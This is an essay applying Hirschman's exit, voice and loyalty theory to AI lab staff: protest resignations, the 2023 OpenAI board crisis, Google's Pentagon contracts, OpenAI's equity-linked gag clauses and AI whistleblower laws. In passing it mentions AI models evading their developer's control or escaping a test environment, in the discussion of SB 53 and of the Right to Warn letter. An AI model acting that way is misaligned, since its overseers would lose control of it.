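# Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty applied to AI labs and AI-rich states

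## Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty

The theory of exit, voice and loyalty describes what people do when an organisation they belong to, buy from or live under gets worse. The economist Albert Hirschman set it out in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Responses to Decline in Firms, Organizations, and States*. Discontented people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, affects which they choose. Researchers have since applied the theory to marriages, workplaces, schools, trade policy and revolutions. Few people writing about AI have used it, although the same choice faces an engineer who objects to what an AI company is doing and a citizen whose government could manage without her work.

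Exit includes leaving an organisation or a country, giving up a product, and withdrawing labour, money or support. A union member who quits because the leaders are poor exits, and so does a driver who switches to another make of car. Voice is any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs rather than escape it, from a private complaint to a mass protest. Drivers use voice when they jointly press a carmaker for safer vehicles. Hirschman thought economists had studied almost only exit and political scientists almost only voice, and he aimed much of the book at his fellow economists. One target was Milton Friedman, who wanted parents to have vouchers for private schools so that they could express their views "directly", by taking their children away, instead of through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might think it more direct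 for parents to say what their views are.

### Why the best critics leave first

Hirschman began with a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. Trucks competed with them for freight even over long distances, and standard economics predicted that losing customers would force the managers to improve the service, but it didn't. The state covered the losses, so falling revenue did not worry the managers, and the shippers who would have complained loudest had already switched to trucks.

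Public schools are a fuller example of the mechanism. Suppose a public school gets worse while a nearby private school charges fees but teaches better. The parents who care most about education leave first, because they notice the decline soonest and are the most willing to pay. They are also the parents who would have come to meetings, written to the school board and organised the others. The school may lose only a few pupils, but it loses its best critics, and the families who remain will put up with more. By contrast, when a seller raises the price of an unchanged product, the customers who valued it least leave and the keenest stay. If the private school gets worse, its demanding parents stay and fight the decline from inside, because they have nowhere better to go. Officials at the public school may even welcome the departures because they then face fewer complaints. Hirschman also thought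 of voice as an art that people lose if they can always leave instead.

Managers also learn very little from exit, because they can see that something is wrong but have to guess what. In a follow-up essay, first printed in 1974 and also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman contrasted the detail in a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". He thought the difference mattered most where producers do not yet know how to do the job well. His example was day care for small children, a service that people wanted before anyone had clear standards for it. Managers may not even notice a problem if several firms are equally bad and unhappy customers move between them, because each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

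The same essay revised the book's view of voice as a chore that people would rather leave to others. After the American protests of 1970, which followed the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, Hirschman concluded that people sometimes value taking part for its own sake. He expected this chiefly where a public interest is at stake. Customers would switch brands if a food tasted worse, for example, but would protest if it was a health hazard. Similarly, the usual rule for shareholders was to sell if they disliked the management, but when the complaint was about pollution or racial discrimination, several large universities kept their shares and pressed the company to change.

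In Hirschman's account, loyalty matters because it keeps demanding members from leaving. A loyal member stays longer than a dispassionate calculation would justify, and while she stays she has a reason to speak up. She may also hesitate to leave for a reason other than affection, if the harm the organisation does would still affect her afterwards. When loyalty is too weak, critics leave before anyone has heard them.

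### Leaving and speaking as separate choices

Barry (1974), in a review article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, criticized Hirschman for writing as if a discontented person chose between exit and voice. Barry pointed out that she makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, which can combine in four ways.

| | Speaks | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves** | Protest resignation: she goes and says publicly why | Silent exit: she switches school, brand or employer |
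| **Stays** | Voice from within: she complains, organises or votes for change | Silent acceptance: she puts up with it |

The bottom right-hand cell, where people stay and say nothing, is the most serious problem for Hirschman's scheme, because it means that closing off exit need not produce voice. Barry also criticized the concept of loyalty, calling it an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could bring in whenever people failed to leave, and so explain almost any outcome. He added that loyal people may simply be better at suffering in silence.

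Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, preserved part of the idea by separating two kinds of loyalty. Loyalty can act as a tax on exit, when leaving feels like betrayal. Leaders can then offer loyal members less because they will stay anyway. Loyalty can also act as a subsidy to voice, when members feel a duty to try to improve the organization and so find the effort less of a burden. This second kind can leave members better off. Gehlbach suggests distinguishing the two by how leaders treat loyal members, since bad treatment points to a tax on exit.

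### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, the German Democratic Republic seemed to follow the pattern of the declining school, with exit weakening voice. West Germany was next door, shared its language and gave East Germans citizenship on arrival. Even after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, at least 10,000 people left each year. The regime encouraged some of its loudest opponents to go in order to be rid of them. After the violent suppression of an uprising in 1953, East Germany stayed quiet, while discontent broke out repeatedly in neighbouring communist states.

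In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. By the logic of Hirschman's school example, their departure should have weakened the opposition at home, but the crowds in Leipzig, Dresden and East Berlin grew. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, while others shouted "We're staying here". Activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman that one meaning of the second slogan was "You won't get rid of us". The Wall opened in November, and by December the government was negotiating with the opposition.

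Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that the events contradicted Hirschman's model insofar as it treated the two as rivals. One explanation he gave is that the state looked weak because it could not stop the mass flight, which made protest seem less dangerous. The departures may also have shown people how many of their neighbours were as unhappy as they were. And people who felt attached to the country were pushed to speak out as they saw it empty.

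The case is hard to interpret because the Soviet Union also let Poland and Hungary reform without intervening that year, which alone may have persuaded East Germans that they could march safely. Local evidence helps because Soviet policy was the same for every town. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, whose 2003 findings Gehlbach reports, compared counties and municipalities and found that protest increased with emigration at low levels of emigration and decreased at high levels. Some exit seems to have encouraged voice, but a lot of it removed the people who would have protested. Pfaff developed a wider theory of collective action from this interplay in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006).

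In Hirschman's theory, exit sometimes weakens voice and sometimes strengthens it, so the theory needs to specify when each happens. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in a review also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, found three decades of results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was, and attributed this to the scheme being more complex than it looks. Gehlbach offered an answer using a game. Citizens first decide whether to take on the burden of organising. If they do, they bargain with their leaders and the two sides split evenly whatever they gain by avoiding exit. If they don't, the leaders offer them just enough to stop them leaving.

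Suppose the policy in dispute is worth 1 in total, the leaders are left with 0.2 if the citizens leave, and organising reduces the citizens' payoff by 0.2. If leaving is worth only 0.2 to the citizens, organising raises their share from 0.2 to 0.5, so they organise. If leaving is worth 0.6, organising raises their share only from 0.6 to 0.7, so they don't. A better exit therefore makes citizens quieter, as Hirschman feared, but the quiet citizens end up with 0.6, twice the 0.3 that the organised ones have after subtracting the 0.2. Once citizens have organised, a better exit only helps them, because their leaders must concede more to keep them. Leaders in this game always gain by making it harder to organise. Closing the border can help or hurt them, because trapped citizens will accept less but have more reason to organise.

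### A game between a citizen and a government

Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) departs further from Hirschman. He treated decline as an accident that managers would want to repair if they knew about it. In the paper's game, the government makes things worse on purpose because it gains by doing so. Hirschman also saw loyalty as an attachment, whereas in the game a loyal citizen is one who accepts the change and carries on as before, usually because she can do nothing about it.

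The game starts after the government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen, for example by raising her taxes or cutting a service. She moves first and can leave, accept the loss or speak. If she leaves, she gets her exit payoff, E, which is the value of her next-best option to her. If she speaks, she loses c, which covers her time and effort and any punishment she risks. The government then either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay. Keeping her is worth L to the government, in votes, taxes, investment or legitimacy.

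| How the game ends | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks and the government gives the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks, the government ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks, the government ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Players who think ahead reason backwards from the last move. Suppose E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 2. If the citizen speaks and the government ignores her, she gets 0.1 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she will leave. The government can foresee that ignoring her would leave it with only the benefit, worth 1, while giving way would keep a citizen worth 2, so it gives way. The citizen can foresee this too, so she speaks and gets her benefit back, which leaves her with 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving at once and 0 for staying silent.

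With E = −0.1 and everything else unchanged, leaving is worse for the citizen than accepting the loss. If she speaks and the government ignores her, she gets −0.3 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she stays. The government needs her as much as before, but it can ignore her and keep both the benefit and the citizen, for a total of 3 rather than the 2 it would get by giving way. She knows that speaking would lower her payoff by 0.2 without changing the government's decision, so she keeps quiet.

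A good exit option isn't enough either. If E is back at 0.3 and L falls to 0.5, the government would rather keep the benefit, worth 1, than keep the citizen, and she leaves without speaking up. So voice works only if two conditions hold. The citizen needs a credible exit threat, meaning that she would do better by leaving than by staying and accepting the change (E above 0). The government must also depend on her, valuing her cooperation more than the benefit it took (L above 1). Clark, Golder and Golder call a government that does not need her autonomous. Even when both conditions hold, she speaks up only if it is worth the trouble. With E = 0.9, she would leave even though the government would have given way. Clark, Golder and Golder use this to explain why rich people under repressive regimes so often emigrate instead of fighting.

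If the government in the model can decide at the outset whether to take the benefit, it leaves citizens alone when it depends on them and they have good exit options. These most powerful citizens never need to speak, so an observer who counts protests or lobbying visits will miss their influence. The authors think this is one reason why Washington rescued the banks faster than the carmakers in 2008, and they use related reasoning about oil states. Silence is just as hard to interpret when citizens cannot leave. Most observers thought the East German government was fairly autonomous because its people were quiet. Once those people could leave, they protested and the government gave way, so it had depended on them all along.

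That reading of 1989 fits the game imperfectly. The citizen in the game wins because she herself will leave if the government ignores her, whereas many of the marchers in Leipzig were announcing that they would stay. Gehlbach plausibly suggests that the people who were still free to leave may have strengthened the bargaining position of those who negotiated.

Clark, Golder and Golder also consider what happens when a citizen and the government are unsure about each other. The citizen may speak up because she wrongly believes the government needs her, and be ignored. If the government cannot tell who is able to leave, it may give way to people who cannot, so those people benefit from keeping that hidden.

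How far the game refutes Hirschman depends on whether the decline is accidental or deliberate. If managers let quality slip without noticing, they can learn something useful from a complaint, and may act on it whether or not the person complaining could leave. If they knowingly took the benefit, they learn nothing new from the complaint except that the person might leave. The paper argues that Hirschman got the logic backwards when he wrote that people decide whether to leave in light of how well voice might work. But he also wrote in the same book that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, so the disagreement is only about whether voice can ever work without that possibility.

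### When there is no way out

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues that it can. He objects that the game has only one citizen, who may stand for a group, and that its designers explicitly set aside the question of how thousands of people come to act together. Schoppa considers that question most of politics. Everyone would enjoy the results of a successful protest whether or not they joined it, so each person is tempted to let others take the risk. If few people join, the protest fails and they suffer for it, but if enough join, it succeeds with little harm to anyone. Success therefore depends heavily on what people expect their neighbours to do.

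Having no way out can change those expectations. Schoppa borrows the case of a dictator who wonders whether he can safely raise water charges fivefold. Nobody can give up water or buy it elsewhere, so the rise hits everyone at once and everyone knows it. People who cannot easily move away also build the ties between neighbours and workmates that make organising possible. A ruler who does not know how much people will bear might double the charge first, watch for grumbling, and pull back long before a crowd is able to overthrow him.

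Schoppa concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. Across a wide range between these extremes, exit is too difficult to worry governments but available enough to keep people from organising. A little more school choice could therefore leave parents with less influence than they would have with no choice at all.

Schoppa reached this curve by reasoning, and he asks for experiments and observational studies to test it. He also makes a large assumption, that the cost of voice is modest and fixed. East Germans had no easy way out for most of the years after 1961 and did not rise up, plausibly because protest was so dangerous. Schoppa also grants that if a government and its citizens are dividing a fixed pie, and each knows everything about the other, the citizens must still be able to threaten to withdraw their support. Clark, Golder and Golder would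 call that exit, because they count any refusal of loyalty as exit, including abstaining at an election, working less or moving one's savings. By that definition, the people who cannot do without water can exit through a general strike or a refusal to pay taxes, but only once they have organised.

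## Leaving AI companies, and threatening to leave

A parent who moves her child out of a declining school has mostly escaped the problem. In chapter 7 of his 1970 book, Hirschman considered organisations whose members cannot escape by leaving, because what the organisation produces affects everyone. Economists call such products public goods when people want them, as with national defence, and Hirschman called the unwanted ones public evils. An official who resigns over a reckless foreign policy, for example, still has to live with any war it starts.

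Her decision therefore depends on how the government would behave without her. If she thinks it would behave worse, she has a reason to stay even if she has no affection for it. The more dangerous its policy becomes, the more harm she could prevent, so the argument for staying becomes more persuasive and she may never leave. Hirschman suspected that this reasoning was usually an excuse for opportunism, but he conceded that in the nuclear powers some "spinelessness" among enlightened officials might be useful, because a few of them would still have influence when a crisis came. Later in the book he explained why such influence can be small. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War became the recognised dissenters in Lyndon Johnson's administration, which soothed their consciences and let their colleagues discount objections they had learned to expect.

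Hirschman wrote nothing about AI, but a safety researcher at an AI lab is in much the same position as the official. If she thinks advanced AI could kill billions of people, resigning will not make her any safer, and someone less careful may take over her work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used voice from within in September 2026, when he described the growing dangers of faster AI progress, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

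Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over a military contract, thinks people overrate the case for staying. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, preferred having a seat at the table to relying on a formal governance board. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) replies that Hassabis had that seat for every contract in dispute, and that the most important one contained nothing binding on the points that worried staff. He adds that people who publicly draw a line and stay after their employer crosses it make their next promise less believable. Turner allows that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Outsiders cannot check this, and the argument for staying seems hard to refute if the person making it can always point to a worse outcome that didn't happen.

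Most people whom advanced AI could harm don't face this dilemma, because they don't work at a lab and so can't resign from one. They can stop using a chatbot, but that wouldn't make them safer. Outside experts can occasionally withdraw their cooperation. In 2018, 50 signatories promised to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon said that it would not work on such weapons. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives this as an example of researchers organising among themselves.

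### What resignations tell outsiders

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His co-leader, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left the same week without a public complaint. By August Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who had resigned, estimated that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

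When Leike resigned from OpenAI in protest, he publicly described what was wrong in enough detail for the company to fix it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, was less specific when he left in February 2026. He published a letter saying that the world was in peril and that it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions, but he did not name a decision that Anthropic could reverse. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and argued in the *New York Times* that advertising would tempt the company to exploit what users had confided to ChatGPT.

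None of these resignations clearly changed the policy that prompted it. OpenAI broke up Leike's team. Later that month it set up a safety committee of the board, but the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI went ahead with advertising after Hitzig left. The clearest effect of the 2024 departures was on OpenAI's exit contracts, which had discouraged former staff from criticising the company.

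Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do similar work. For OpenAI, this looks like the declining school losing its best critics to a competitor. It is harder to say whether the world is better off. If Anthropic is the more careful company, Leike's research may do more good there. But a stronger Anthropic also puts more pressure on OpenAI to move quickly, and a dangerous system from either company would be a public evil for the staff of both. Anthropic's own history illustrates the problem, since its founders had left OpenAI.

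Outsiders also have to tell principled departures from ordinary ones. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left the startup Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI, without presenting the move as a matter of conscience. Current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Fortune (2026) attributed recent departures from that lab to large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the prospect of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and falling morale. If many people are leaving for money, managers can easily attribute a silent exit to money too.

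Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, and in August Dean left with three colleagues to found a startup. Turner, who had urged him to oppose the deal, credits him with honouring the pledge, but also says that no public information connects his departure to the deal. Dean's exit may have hurt Google more than any other that year, but managers could learn almost nothing from it about military contracts, at least from what was public.

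### The threat to empty OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors. The employees demanded that the whole board resign after appointing two new independent directors, and that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, return. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to run.

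A threat by several hundred people to resign is usually hard to believe, because each of them would have to find another job and might hope that the others would go first. Microsoft largely removed this difficulty by offering every OpenAI employee a job, and one of its executives promised to match their pay. In the formal game, this raised everyone's exit payoff at once. Staying had also become less attractive, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some employees later told *Business Insider* that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft, so the threat may have been partly a bluff, but the board could not safely assume that it was.

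The game also requires that the people receiving the threat depend on those making it. OpenAI's board was unusual in this respect because the company was controlled by a non-profit whose duty was to humanity, not shareholders. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". A board that really believed this would have been autonomous and could have let the staff leave. But the staff were threatening to continue building advanced AI at Microsoft, beyond the non-profit's control, so even a board that cared only about public evils had a reason to give way. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and the share sale later went ahead.

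The episode can be read as evidence of employee power. In less than a week, a workforce without a union reversed a decision that the board had never properly explained to it. Critics see the defeat of a board meant to restrain the company even when investors and staff objected. Its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, and people with a large financial interest in the outcome, supported by the biggest investor, showed that it could not use that power.

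Both readings seem right, since one concerns how much power the employees had and the other concerns what they used it for. A law firm reviewing the events concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, so the staff did not overrule a particular safety decision. But the same threat would probably have worked against such a decision. Hirschman's theory explains when an organisation will listen to its members, but their demands need not be good for anyone else.

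### Military contracts in 2018 and 2026

Google employees had won a dispute on behalf of outsiders five years earlier. In March 2018 they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By April about 3,000 had signed a protest letter, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion.

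The effects lasted, though not in the way the employees wanted. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025. But a year later, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again.

By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, and was threatening to punish Anthropic for refusing. That month, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of both companies to join Anthropic in refusing to allow their models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. This is the kind of collective-action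 problem Schoppa describes, except that here the parties who needed to know what the others would do were companies.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within days. After criticism from staff and the public, Altman admitted that the company had rushed it and added wording against the surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation, but OpenAI kept the contract.

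At Google, Turner had concluded that another petition would achieve little by itself. He reasoned that the company would not care if 100 research engineers left, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. Losing ten of those people might be enough to make it care, or losing only Dean, whom any technology company would want to hire and whose departure could badly damage Google's Gemini models. Turner's plan was for Dean to tell Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he could not stay if the company signed. Several senior employees had signalled that they would support him. Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules to present to Pichai, so that Pichai could not satisfy Dean with a vague promise.

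Turner does not cite Hirschman, but the plan was an attempt to create a credible threat of exit by one person the company depended on. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the Pentagon's doubts about Google. Turner infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave, in which case nobody tested the plan.

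In late April more than 560 employees, or over 600 by Turner's count, asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google signed anyway. Its contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC investigation. The contract also has a sentence against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner points out that its wording, "should not", does not bind the Pentagon. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

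Protest resignations followed. A Google director left in June, as Collins reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026), and two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and seemed to know little about it. Biddle (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori objected to contracts already in force rather than to a speculative AI catastrophe. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

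These exits did not end the Pentagon agreement that had prompted the letters, but Google made some concessions on other matters. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori helped force Google to reverse its policy on gagging former staff. Google had earlier stopped bidding for a drone contract, which Turner attributes to an internal ethics review.

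Several things had changed since 2018. Google executives had described Maven to staff as a small contract, worth about $9 million, so giving it up lost the company little revenue. In 2026 the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggested that refusing could be very expensive, and Turner notes that Google also had antitrust cases to worry about. The protest was smaller, with about a fifth as many signatures as in 2018, although the company had more than doubled in size. Google engineers who objected to military work also had fewer places to go, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had signed similar agreements. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most, but in the game's terms the government's offer had become worth more to Google than the employees who opposed it.

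### Scarce talent and automated research

Belfield takes the idea of voice from Hirschman, by way of research on trade unions, and argues that AI workers had won so much by 2019 because they were scarce and shared a culture. He adopts a definition of bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side if there is no agreement while limiting one's own. AI specialists could do this because replacements were hard to find and a lab could not continue with only a few staff. They could also embarrass companies that depended on the public's goodwill. Low union membership and confidentiality agreements worked against them.

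Hassabis said much the same in 2019, in a remark that opens Belfield's paper. He advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all respondents. Belfield warned that the advantage of scarcity might not last, because universities were training more specialists and newcomers might not share the older community's norms. Published estimates of the existing talent pool ranged from about 22,000 people to 300,000.

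Competition for top researchers was still intense in 2026. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes several leading figures, including a co-leader of Gemini, leaving Google for rival labs while its newest model was months late. As in the formal game, a very good outside offer can lead people to leave without arguing first. Researchers who might have bargained over the Pentagon contract could instead collect a large signing payment elsewhere.

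Cohesion seems to be the scarcer resource. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter, when the demand matched their loyalty to Altman and their financial interests. A much smaller share of the workforce signed the military letters of 2026, when signing meant risking their careers for strangers. Belfield had doubted that the AI community would remain more united than those who wanted an accommodation with the military.

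Automation threatens the other half of Belfield's explanation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models. OpenAI still calls people central to the work. The 46% refers to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it does not mean that agents could replace 46% of the staff.

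Anthropic told prospective investors in the autumn of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, based on an investigation by her colleagues at the evaluation group METR.

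For now, AI agents could make some employees more powerful. If a researcher directs agents that do the work of a large team, her departure hurts the lab more than it used to. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. Engineers whose tasks the agents take over lose leverage, which would make labs even more dependent on the few stars Turner had in mind. Those few would organise more easily than 600 people would, but they also tend to have the best outside offers and the most stock.

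If agents eventually learn to direct the research as well, star researchers will lose their leverage too, and a lab could continue with the skeleton crew that Belfield thought impossible. Expecting this would give employees a reason to make their demands while their departure would still hurt the lab, and managers a reason to promise a review and wait.

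## Speaking out: contracts that punish it and laws that protect it

An employee whose departure would do a lab little harm may still be able to hurt it by explaining why she left. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts penalised such explanations. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist whom Willison (2024) quotes, had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all her vested equity (the shares or share-like units she had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

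Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the contract. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he put nearly $2 million at risk to keep his right to warn the public. Few people could afford to do the same. In Barry's four combinations, the contract turned a protest resignation into a silent exit. An employee who left quietly lost nothing, but the contract raised c, the cost of speaking in the formal game, by the full value of her shares.

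This silence has little to do with loyalty in Hirschman's sense, which delays exit. OpenAI's contract applied to people who were already leaving, whatever they felt about the company, and it paid for their silence with shares they had already earned. Hirschman expected something like this. He wrote in 1970 that managers have a short-run interest in avoiding both desertions and complaints, so they will tend to design institutions that discourage both.

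The secrecy clause also stopped employees from explaining that they had signed away their right to complain, which made their silent exits even harder to interpret than usual. The silence of those who signed would have made the few public critics look more isolated than they were.

Sam Altman responded the day after Piper's article, in a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But the fact that OpenAI never carried out the threat is a weak defence, because the threat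 could keep people quiet without being carried out.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements. The reversal took less than a week. Sayidali and colleagues attribute it to media coverage and say that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI may also have worried about recruitment, since engineers are less likely to accept shares as pay if the company might later cancel them.

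### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

The signatories argued that AI labs know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. That leaves employees among the few people who could hold a lab to account. But their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the danger. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and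 many of the risks that worried the signatories, such as a lab building a system it couldn't control, were not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies for four commitments. First, they would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish critics through their vested equity. Second, they would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Third, they would let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets were protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

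Labs have a reasonable objection to the last of these. An employee who goes public may give away valuable research to competitors or help an attacker, even if she means well. For example, a detailed account of how a model could get out of its test environment might help someone who wants to let one out. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to tell the public. This leaves open who decides that a process is adequate or that it has failed. OpenAI pointed out at the time that it already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline to the company falls short of the letter's standard, which included regulators and an outside body.

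In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

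SEC rules can help people who want to report a worry about dangerous AI. They forbid companies to impede anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation, including by contract. Sayidali and colleagues trace these rules to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and to later rulemaking aimed at the ways companies bought silence. The rules are of limited use to an AI researcher, because creating a danger usually doesn't violate securities law, though misleading investors about it can.

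### What the laws cover

In September 2025, California became the first state to adopt whistleblower rules specifically for AI labs, in a law called SB 53. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover dangers as well as crimes. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

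| | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee who reports a violation | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of law | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 |
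| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages; penalties of up to $10,000 |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Much the same as in New York | Supervisors, officers and government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and penalties |
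| European Union | Workers, former workers, contractors, and relatives who might suffer | Actual or likely breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer and public authorities; the public in some circumstances | Compensation and other remedies under each country's law |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees; contractors too in the 2026 version | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, federal authorities and Congress | Reinstatement, back pay and compensation |

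SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of a few things listed in the law, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that under this wording a danger to 49 people would not be serious enough to report, whereas New York's law covers significant harm to one person. The institute also worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can predict with much confidence how much harm a new kind of system is likely to cause.

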